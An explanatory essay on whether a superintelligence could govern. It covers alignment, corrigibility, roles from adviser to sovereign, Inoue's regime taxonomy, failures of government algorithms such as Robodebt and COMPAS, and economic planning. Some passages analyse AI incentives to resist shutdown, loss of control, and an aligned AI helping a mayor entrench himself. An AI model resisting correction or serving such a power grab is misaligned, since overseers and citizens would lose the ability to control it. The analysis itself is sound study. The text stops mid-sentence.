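# Could a superintelligence govern, and would its rule be democratic or authoritarian?

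## What would it mean for a superintelligence to govern?

Government by superintelligence is a hypothetical arrangement in which an AI far more capable than any person does some or all of the work of a state. An early precursor is Plato's idea of philosopher-kings, who were to rule because they knew best. One question is whether such an AI could write laws, collect taxes and settle disputes better than officials do. Another is who could give it orders and who could stop it. A country governed this way might have excellent hospitals but nobody able to dismiss the government.

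### Superintelligence

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. The definition leaves open what the intellect would be made of and whether it would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects that someone could hold a conversation with. By the same reasoning, a finance ministry is not a superintelligence, even if it far outperforms each of its clerks.

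Other definitions use different thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a US bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, so an AI merely level with people would count. Press reports of the bill's launch, such as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), gave the higher threshold of exceeding human ability. The bill's summary also covers any AI able to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A system brilliant at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at everything else might meet this second, political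 test.

In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The phrase may therefore mean any AI when it appears in US government papers. The hard political questions arise with Bostrom's stricter sense, an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, because people may be unable to check what such a system does.

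In November 2026, people disagreed widely about how soon superintelligence would arrive. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" after an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The proof was still under scrutiny, according to Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner suggests that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, while Yann LeCun, once Meta's chief AI scientist, scoffs that AI still lacks full self-driving, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People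 Are Directionally Correct*, notes that belief in imminent superintelligence combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast, and that a person can accept the first while doubting the second.

### Alignment and corrigibility

An aligned AI reliably pursues the goals that somebody meant it to have, so the definition is incomplete until it specifies who that is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that may refuse a user's instruction because the instruction contradicts its alignment training. In refusing, the system disobeys its user but remains aligned with its developer.

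The same paper separates alignment from control. On its account, a system perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable, and safety measures might still control an unaligned one, though researchers dispute whether such measures could ever be enough for highly capable systems. The claim about perfect alignment holds only if the developer's goals include staying in charge. If a developer trains an AI to house as many families as possible without considering obedience, the AI could faithfully serve that goal and resist a city council that votes to cut its funds.

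A separate word, "corrigible", describes an AI that accepts correction, replacement or shutdown by the people entitled to order it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, takes the term from the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues, who define it as cooperation with corrective interventions despite incentives to resist. These incentives exist because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it is still running. Rost compares corrigibility to a constitutional limit on an office, whose holder accepts that others can narrow or revoke the mandate. Rost considers it an open question whether anyone can build corrigibility into a system capable of resisting. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the opposite condition, in which people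 are "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Any account of corrigibility must also specify who can correct the system. The right to switch it off might belong to an electorate, but it might equally belong to a general or a company's board.

### A ladder of roles

Governments make rules, apply them to particular cases, judge disputes, raise and spend money, and command force. A city with $200 million to spend on housing next year does all five. The council decides who qualifies for help, officials process the applications, a tribunal hears appeals, taxpayers fund the program, and police officers carry out evictions. An AI could do a little of this work or a lot of it.

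As an **adviser**, the AI forecasts the results of each way a council could spend its housing budget, such as how many flats construction would add or how many evictions rent subsidies would prevent. Councillors then vote, and they may choose the plan the AI ranked last.

If the AI is an **administrator**, the council still sets the sums and the rules, but the AI applies them to each household. This involves some policy-making, because a rule that gives priority to "urgent need" doesn't settle whether a pregnant woman sleeping on a friend's sofa comes before a pensioner who cannot climb the stairs to his flat. A family that the AI turns down can appeal to a human tribunal. Democracies already delegate binding decisions to unelected experts such as central bankers. Rost explains that they can safely do so because the legislature can monitor the experts, assess their performance and take the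 power back.

The **citizens' delegate** gets its authority from the resident it represents. Each resident has an AI delegate that votes or bargains over the $200 million on her behalf, using information about her rent, her commute and her opinion of tower blocks. She can overrule or dismiss it at any time, but she has no control over her neighbours' delegates. If one company supplies all the delegates, it has more influence over the vote than any party whip has had.

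An AI **office-holder** would be the city's housing commissioner, or its mayor. It would sign the budget in its own right, under laws that others wrote. A council could dismiss it, and courts could strike down its orders. People have already taken symbolic steps toward this. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) mentions Albania's minister built on a large language model, and Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 using a chatbot called VIC.

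A **sovereign** AI has no council above it. It decides whether the city should have public housing, how large the housing budget is, which taxes pay for it, and who may appeal to whom. It also commands the police. A handover is the deliberate transfer of this final authority from people to AI.

The ladder ranks formal powers, but an AI can have more real power than its formal role gives it. If a council's superintelligent adviser has been right forty times in a row, for reasons the councillors could not follow, they will find it hard to vote against its next recommendation, and voters may punish them if they do, even though the AI formally still only advises. Rost describes the general problem as an inversion of the usual principal-agent relation, in which the agent comes to understand the principal far better than the principal understands the agent.

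An AI's role in government does not determine whether the arrangement is democratic. Rost cites Han's classification of AI in government by whether its authority is binding and whether a democratic process backs it. An administrator's decisions are binding, unlike an adviser's forecasts, but they may carry out the will of either an elected council or a military governor.

A sovereign AI also differs from a singleton, a term that *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) introduced for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation. It need not be a machine, since a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could also be a singleton. An AI that ruled one country among many would be sovereign but not a singleton, while a world republic could be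 a singleton and use AI only for advice. A superintelligent singleton might enforce just a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed.

Bostrom thinks that a singleton could end arms races and other coordination failures between states, which is the best reason for wanting one. He worries that a bad singleton would have no neighbouring states. When a state goes wrong today, some of its people can emigrate, its rivals may overtake it, and reformers can point to a better-run country. None of these remedies works against a government that covers the world, so any means of correcting it must exist inside it.

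### Who can contest and remove

Control over a governing AI is democratic when the people who live under its decisions can contest them before someone who can overturn them, and can remove whoever or whatever makes them. It is authoritarian when those powers belong to a small group or to no human at all, and neither classification depends on how good the decisions are.

Two cities could have identical AI housing commissioners and identical results, down to the waiting times and the rents, yet only one might control its AI democratically. In that city, a rejected applicant can go to court, and voters can elect a council that will switch the commissioner off. In the other, only an unelected mayor can contest a rejection or switch the commissioner off. This definition of democratic control concerns only who holds power. It leaves open whether a ruler whom nobody can remove might still have a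 right to rule by governing well, a question on which theories of legitimacy disagree.

The powers have to be usable as well as legal. Rost requires that identifiable human institutions hold the authority to override an AI, and that using it not require abilities they lack. A council that has to rely on the AI's own assessment of how well it is doing does not meet this standard.

A governing AI may answer to the public, through voting, elected bodies and courts. It may instead answer to a few people, such as a ruling party's leaders or the owners of the company that built it, or to nobody.

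Alignment is compatible with both of the first two. If the engineers succeed completely, the housing commissioner does exactly what its principals intend. If its principals are the voters, acting through their council, it spends the $200 million as the council's law directs, reports the results honestly and stands down when told to. If its principal is a mayor who means to stay in office indefinitely, the same system works out which districts he needs, moves the new flats there, and writes a plausible justification for each one. The AI has not malfunctioned in the mayor's case, because it is still corrigible and is aligned with him. Successful alignment may even make his position stronger, since a human housing department would contain people who might stall, leak or resign.

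An AI that serves the public can come to serve an autocrat without any change in its code. This happens if it obeys a lawful mayor and keeps obeying after the mayor cancels the next election.

Some sceptics about superintelligence think that rule by a few people is the only real danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, whom Common Dreams quoted in November 2026, denied that superintelligence is coming and said the risk comes from the "technofascists" who control the software. Her point about control holds whether or not superintelligence is coming, because an AI well short of superintelligence can monitor a population for whoever controls the AI.

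The case in which the AI answers to nobody has more than one form. The familiar one is failed alignment, where a system pursues goals that no one gave it and people cannot stop it. A handover could also lead there, if people built an AI to look after everyone's interests and gave up the right to correct it. Wang wrote in the same November post that "we should not be okay with" a handover of society to AI, though the idea has defenders. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make humans lose control without any AI gaining it. In the housing example, the AI agents that handle payments, allocations and inspections might interfere with one another until officials could no longer steer the budget and no AI was steering it either.

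### Inoue's six regimes

Misaki Inoue, an independent researcher, has tried to classify such possibilities fully, using Aristotle's two questions about every constitution, how many rule and for whose benefit. Inoue applies them to three scenarios. In the singleton scenario, one AI, or the organisation controlling it, monopolises superintelligence. In the multipolar scenario, several states or companies have it and compete. In the ecosystem scenario, which comes from Japanese discussions of AI alignment, many AIs, people and firms depend on one another.

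| Scenario | Number who rule | Rule for the common good | Rule for the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | One | Philosopher-king, monarchy | Tyranny |
| Multipolar | Few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Ecosystem | Many | Polity (Aristotle's good form of rule by the many) | Mob rule |

In this scheme, the difference between the philosopher-king and the tyrant is whether alignment succeeds. Inoue expects competing powers to form an oligarchy and calls the cooperative outcome "highly improbable". Inoue favours the ecosystem scenario because superintelligent systems would want to preserve a network whose collapse would threaten their own goals. That argument depends on the machines continuing to need the humans in the network. If they came to need only each other, they would still have a reason to keep the network stable, but no particular reason to keep people influential in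 it.

The taxonomy usefully shows how many regimes are possible, but its categories obscure how much control people have over their rulers. It counts both an AI that rules and a company that rules through an AI as "one ruler", although people could still arrest or outvote the humans who run the company. The many who rule in the ecosystem include AI agents, so citizens might be a small minority of the rulers. And because Aristotle's second question is about benefit, the taxonomy classes a kindly superintelligence that nobody can switch off as good, along with constitutional arrangements that the people living under them could change.

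## How much do algorithms already govern, and with what results?

Algorithmic governance is the use of automated systems to make, apply or enforce decisions about people. In most cases the software has a limited role, advising an official or administering a rule, and much of this work requires nothing more advanced than a spreadsheet. Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Government by Algorithm*, examined 142 US federal departments, agencies and subagencies and found that 45% had at least experimented with AI. China has used automated systems to monitor its own officials. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, counts private companies as governing too, because the software that ranks posts and search results shapes what people can learn about matters such as voting and public health.

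### From the counter to the code

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, gives the standard account of how automation changes a state. It starts with an official who meets a student applying for a grant, reads her papers and uses judgment to decide whether she qualifies. Once the office has computers, the official fills in fields on a screen and the program steers the decision. Later the program decides ordinary cases by itself. For example, a speed camera photographs a car, the system looks up the number plate, and the owner gets a fine without any official considering the case. The remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer the telephone.

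On this account, discretion moves to the people who turn a statute into code. If the housing office described earlier were automated, a designer would decide in advance whether the pregnant woman or the pensioner was in more "urgent need", perhaps by giving 20 points for pregnancy and 15 for trouble with stairs. The designer is unelected and may not think of the choice as policy. Bovens and Zouridis also worried about rigidity, since a program applies its rule even to people the legislature never had in mind. The remedies they discussed included publishing the decision rules and letting someone depart from them in hard cases.

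In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues more broadly that a decision that binds the public, however good, needs a procedure that people can take part in and understand. Algorithms, he argues, can prevent people from doing either. He adapts an older worry about rule by experts, set out by David Estlund. If some political decisions are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, it can seem to follow that those people should decide. In Danaher's version, algorithms take the experts' place, and the pressure to defer to them grows as they get better at finding good decisions.

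He considers two responses and doubts both. A society could refuse to use the systems, but it would lose whatever benefits they bring, which might include saving lives. Or it could keep them and add human reviewers or require explanations, but reviewers may be unable to keep up with systems it adopted because they outperform people.

One objection to Danaher is that few citizens can follow a central bank's models or a tax code either. Some experts can, though, and a court can order them to explain. His argument is weakest for simple systems that officials have kept secret, since publishing how they work would fix the problem. It gets stronger as systems rely more on reasoning that no expert can reconstruct.

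### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits according to how much a person earns each fortnight. In 2015 the government began checking past payments against annual income records from the tax office, and in 2016 it automated the checks. The scheme, known as Robodebt, divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

Suppose a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, earning A$26,000, and then claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so it looks as though she hid that amount each fortnight while on benefits. The department would ask her to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips several years old. If she couldn't, it raised a debt. At its height, the automated scheme started about 20,000 such cases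 a week, about as many as officials had previously pursued by hand in a year.

In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. By then the government had conceded a test case and abandoned averaging. It refunded about A$750 million, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

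The software did the arithmetic correctly, and the statute was sound, since it required debts to be calculated from fortnightly income. The fault lay with the officials and ministers who built and kept a scheme that broke the statute. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set averaged debts aside as having no legal basis, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The department didn't contest those rulings in a higher court, where a loss would have bound it, and it went on averaging other people's income for more than two years.

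### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as frauds or demanded that they repay childcare benefits they couldn't afford to return. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and sent those with the highest scores to officials for manual checks. One input was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reported that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so parents who asked what they had done wrong could not get an answer.

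The authority used the model to choose whom to check, but the ruinous sums came from how it interpreted the law. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves. If a family that had received €10,000 could not prove it had paid a few hundred euros itself, the authority reclaimed the whole €10,000. It also refused instalment plans to parents it labelled grossly negligent. Many victims came to its attention without the model. For example, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of all its clients.

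Parents could appeal, but they lost. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it decided that the same law allowed a proportionate approach. A parliamentary inquiry described "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data. The algorithm was to blame for unequal suspicion, but a harsh reading of the law, which the courts should have corrected years earlier, caused most of the harm.

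### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including fleeing an officer. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses a questionnaire and a person's criminal record to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. COMPAS rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the score and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

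Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company, Northpointe, kept the method a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not let it determine the sentence, and that reports must carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that the scores describe groups of offenders. The trial judge had maintained that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By then, courts and prisons elsewhere had used COMPAS on more than a million people.

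Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (2016), which compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with defendants' behaviour over the next two years. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had marked 45% of black defendants as higher risk but only 23% of white ones. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

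Both claims can be true. Take two groups of 100 people, and a score that is equally reliable for each: 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who will. In a group where 50 people reoffend, the score flags 30 of them, along with 20 of the 50 who stay out of trouble, which is 40%. In a group where 40 people reoffend, it flags 24 of them and 16 of the other 60, or 27%. Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gave the general relation:

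false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × c

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If p differs between groups while v and c do not, the false positive rates must differ, unless everyone flagged reoffends. Somebody has to choose which kind of equality matters, and in Wisconsin neither the legislature nor the court had done so.

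The main fault in the *Loomis* case was that the law let a company keep its algorithm secret, which limited what the defendant could contest. He appealed to the state's highest court without being able to examine the algorithm, though no one proved that it had miscalculated.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a software system with an avatar in traditional dress, as a member of his cabinet. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reported that Diella was to manage and award all public contracts and so make the process "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) described a much smaller role, overseeing procurement.

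Diella's legal standing was doubtful from the start. Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people eligible to sit in parliament. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legally the office seems to be an extension of his own. Opponents took the matter to the Constitutional Court. A year after the appointment, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, noted that nobody had been named as legally responsible for Diella and that its procurement role was still being developed.

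In practice, Diella has been a chatbot. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj, interviewed in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026), saw no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. A scripted video message, reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, claims more than 3 million interactions and help with issuing over 160,000 documents. It describes Diella's role in procurement only as a task to "contribute" to reform. *Rama* (Zëri, 2026) reports that at the UN in September 2026 the prime minister described Diella as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, which is much easier to defend than the claim that it would make tenders incorruptible.

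The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, is suing for €1 million, saying she agreed to their use only for the portal assistant. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella but let the case proceed, Ta Nea reported in *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026).

Prosecutors suspect the leaders of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reported that the director and deputy director face charges, that authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. No court has convicted anyone. An Albanian summary of the investigation, *OCCRP*, adds that in August 2025 men with a police siren abducted a technology entrepreneur, hooded him and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew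 complaints against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Software that scores bids would not have protected him, because it can only compare the bids that are submitted. Whoever maintains the software can also decide what data it receives.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates has announced a much larger plan, to run half of its federal government's sectors, services and operations on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out chains of tasks by themselves. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, said in April 2026 that this would happen within two years. In a statement quoted in Mondal's *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government sectors*, he called AI the government's "executive partner" and described models that act "without human intervention". Officials have since been more cautious. The slogan at an August workshop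 for more than 100 federal officials was "Human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026).

By November 2026 the reported progress was mostly preparation. *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* (The Media Line) reports that the cabinet had approved implementation teams and that the government had shown early agents for public services at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and senior officials. In November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries can build and run agents. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 17 partners joined, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, Gulf News) covers the same announcement.

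Whether the country meets its target will depend heavily on what counts towards it. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, said in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought fully autonomous decisions in complex areas were much further off. Under the AI-assisted definition, a licence renewal that an AI agent drafts and a clerk approves could count towards the 50%, even though the clerk would still make the decision.

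The UAE government will judge its departments on how fast they adopt AI, how well they implement it and how far they redesign their work around it, according to Business Today's *World's first AI-run government?* (2026). Robodebt would have scored well on speed and redesign. A better test would include how many decisions people challenge and how many of those turn out to be wrong. The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* notes that the country lacks democratic checks and has limited press freedom. In Australia and the Netherlands, journalists and opposition politicians helped expose the failures, and elected governments were held accountable for them.

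### The "artificial state" and the case for machines

In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), the historian Jill Lepore places such projects in a longer history of the "artificial state", by which she means government by machine. In an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, she says that it arose largely by accident over the 19th and 20th centuries, as people surrendered to automation things they had once done as citizens. In this century, she argues, a few men who run huge corporations are seeking it deliberately and want to replace democratic states with their own rule. She considers the replacement of the public sphere by private platforms the most complete part of the artificial state so far.

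Lepore traces the ambition to the technocracy movement, which was popular in the United States and Canada in the 1930s. The technocrats wanted scientists and engineers to run society without elections, politicians or money, and they wanted to replace people's names with numbers. One of the movement's Canadian leaders, Joshua Haldeman, was Elon Musk's grandfather.

The family connection is striking, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong or that its present holders will succeed. The failures above also support only the part of her account in which states drift into automation. Australian ministers wanted to save money and Dutch politicians wanted to be seen fighting fraud, and neither needed a technology magnate to push them.

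A defender of automation would point out that human officials also make mistakes, and that they decide similar cases differently. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one judge in Miami's immigration court granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 5%. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) reports simulations using a model trained on bail decisions in New York City. In these simulations, following the model could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42% fewer people with no more crime.

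This is good evidence that human judgment leaves a lot of room for improvement, but weaker evidence about what happens after a government adopts the software. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider risk scores in 2011. Releases rose only slightly, and judges drifted back towards their old habits. Consistency also does harm when the rule is wrong. A careless clerk might have miscalculated some of the debts, but Robodebt applied the same mistake to hundreds of thousands of people. However, a consistent mistake is easier to find, and easier to correct in bulk if someone has the power to order the correction.

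### Lessons for a more capable system

Some of these failures came from crude technology. A superintelligent administrator could check payslips each fortnight instead of averaging a year's income, and could send every parent a clear letter about what was missing from her file. It could also predict reoffending better than COMPAS. That would shrink the gap in false positives, but the arithmetic behind the gap applies to any imperfect predictor, so someone would still have to choose what to equalise. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that no established science determines which goal a society should optimise for.

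Greater intelligence would not have helped much with the rest of Robodebt, because the government already had legal advice that averaging was unlawful, and later had tribunal rulings too. A far more capable system would have spotted the problem on the first day, but if it was aligned with the ministers who wanted the savings, it might have written them a better legal defence. Individual appeals would also remain inadequate. If a ruling corrects one person's file but leaves the rule in place, the system can keep making the same decision, more quickly, about everyone else.

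Disclosure and outside checks may work less well on a superintelligence. Disclosure would have let Loomis's lawyers examine a questionnaire and a formula, but a superintelligence's inner workings might make no sense to anyone even if they were published. Tribunal members exposed one of the existing systems by comparing an averaged income with a statute, and reporters exposed another by comparing risk scores with later arrests. Similar checks would still catch a superintelligence's mistake about somebody's wages. But they would be little help in testing its forecast that a new benefit rule will reduce poverty over twenty years, if no human expert could reproduce the forecast and the only second opinion came from a copy of the same system.

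## Could a superintelligence run an economy?

Anyone who runs a whole economy has to decide what every factory makes, which materials it uses and who gets the products, and each of these decisions affects the others. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could do this well. Nearly all of them had human planners in mind, so some of their objections to central planning might not apply to a superintelligence.

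### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state could not plan rationally, however able its planners were. Suppose the state owns every steelworks, railway and hospital, and has 10,000 tonnes of steel that could go into a railway bridge or a hospital. Under private ownership, builders would bid for the steel, and its price would reflect what other buyers would pay for it. When the state owns everything, nobody bids and steel has no market price. The planners know how many tonnes each project needs, but they have no common unit for adding up steel, cement and labour, so they can't tell which project wastes resources.

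The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel and order the managers of state firms to treat it as fixed. Mill managers would expand output until the cost of making one more tonne equalled the price. If firms ordered 12 million tonnes at that price and the mills made only 10 million, the board would raise the price. If steel piled up in warehouses, the board would lower it. Lange later thought that computers had made this trial and error unnecessary because they could solve the market's equations within a second. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

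The economist Friedrich Hayek objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that nobody could give a planning board the facts it needed. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place. A shipper makes a living from knowing which vessels are about to sail half empty, and they would leave before he could report this to a ministry. Other knowledge is hard to put into words, like a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. Hayek argued that prices let people use each other's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without hearing about the mine.

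In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national network, later known as OGAS, that would gather data from factories and help to run the planned economy. The Cosmos Institute puts the network's budget at over a trillion dollars in today's money and says the cost deterred the authorities. Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) gives more weight to rivalry between ministries that wanted to keep control of their own data.

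Chile's socialist government started Project Cybersyn in 1971 with the British management theorist Stafford Beer. Nationalised factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, which checked them for unusual changes. A factory had the first chance to fix its own problem, and officials higher up heard about it only if it persisted. During a truck owners' strike in October 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the trucks that were still running. The coup of September 1973 ended the project. OGAS never ran and Cybersyn ran too briefly, so neither provides much evidence about whether computers can plan an economy.

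AI has revived the question. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who claims that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) has suggested that AI may have changed the problem, even if Hayek was right about his own time. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that Mises and Hayek never explained clearly enough why planning would be impossible in principle. Their arguments conflate several obstacles, and greater intelligence helps with some much more than with others.

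### Computation

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are both simple weighted sums. For example, a textile mill with fixed amounts of cotton and machine time might use it to choose how many sheets and how many towels to make. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asked what it would take to do this for a whole country. For the best algorithms he knew of, the guaranteed number of arithmetic steps grows in proportion to:

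(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of goods, the work grows as n^3.5. Doubling the number of goods then multiplies the work by about 11, and a computer a million times faster can handle only about 52 times as many goods in the same time.

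The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a problem of that size on a desktop machine in a few minutes, which Shalizi generously reduced to one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to decide, and the one-second calculation would take about a thousand years.

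Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because computing time grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Tolerating an error of 1% instead of 0.01% halves the work, which is trivial next to a factor of 30 billion. Lange's idea of setting only the prices doesn't help, since computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan.

Changing the algorithm makes a bigger difference. Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song lowered the exponent to about 2.37 in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (2019), though the result is mainly theoretical. In decentralised exchange, pairs of traders keep swapping goods until no swap helps both. According to a paper by Rob Axtell that Shalizi cites, this gets close to a set of balanced prices with work that grows as n².

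| How the work grows | Work if goods double | Work for 1,000 times the goods | Goods a million times the computing power allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^3.5 (the formula above) | 11 times | 32 billion times | 52 times as many |
| n^2.37 (the 2019 result) | 5 times | 13 million times | 340 times as many |
| n² (decentralised exchange) | 4 times | 1 million times | 1,000 times as many |

The last row describes a market, where the result depends on who happens to trade with whom first. A market also solves an easier problem than a planner does, since traders only have to keep swapping until no swap would suit both sides, while a planner has to maximise a chosen goal.

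The formula is a worst case, however, and real economies have structure that an algorithm can exploit. A bakery needs flour, electricity and perhaps a few dozen other things out of 12 million products. The economists Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell have argued since the late 1980s that planning requires far less computation because each product needs so few inputs. Shalizi points out that an economy still doesn't split into separate problems, because everything competes for the same workers. Both points are right, since sparse connections can speed up a calculation even when no part of it is fully separate.

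Fixed costs are a harder problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries two passengers or two hundred, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. Linear programming can't handle such all-or-nothing choices, and no known method solves problems with them efficiently in general. A superintelligence might find better shortcuts, but it couldn't find a fast general method if none exists.

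A superintelligence might not need a perfect plan to run an economy. Markets don't find one either, partly because fixed costs tend to produce monopolies. A planner that only had to outperform the existing economy could divide the work among millions of programs, each responsible for one factory or district, that exchange prices and quantities. Shalizi observes that each program would then look very much like a firm. More computing power and better algorithms could probably overcome the computational obstacle to planning, though the result might resemble a market with a single owner.

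### Information

Hayek's objection applies even to a planner with unlimited computing power, because the planner can't use facts that never reach it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the objection by turning local, unspoken know-how into data that someone at the centre can copy, and by letting the centre process much more data at once. For example, a shopkeeper once knew best which customers would want peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales records.

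Their model has a headquarters and a number of local managers, such as the head office and branches of a café chain. Owning assets gives people a reason to invest effort in them. If only the manager can hold the local knowledge, it is best for her to own the café too, which is Hayek's conclusion in the language of property rights. Once the knowledge can move, headquarters can own both, and central ownership is certain to produce more when:

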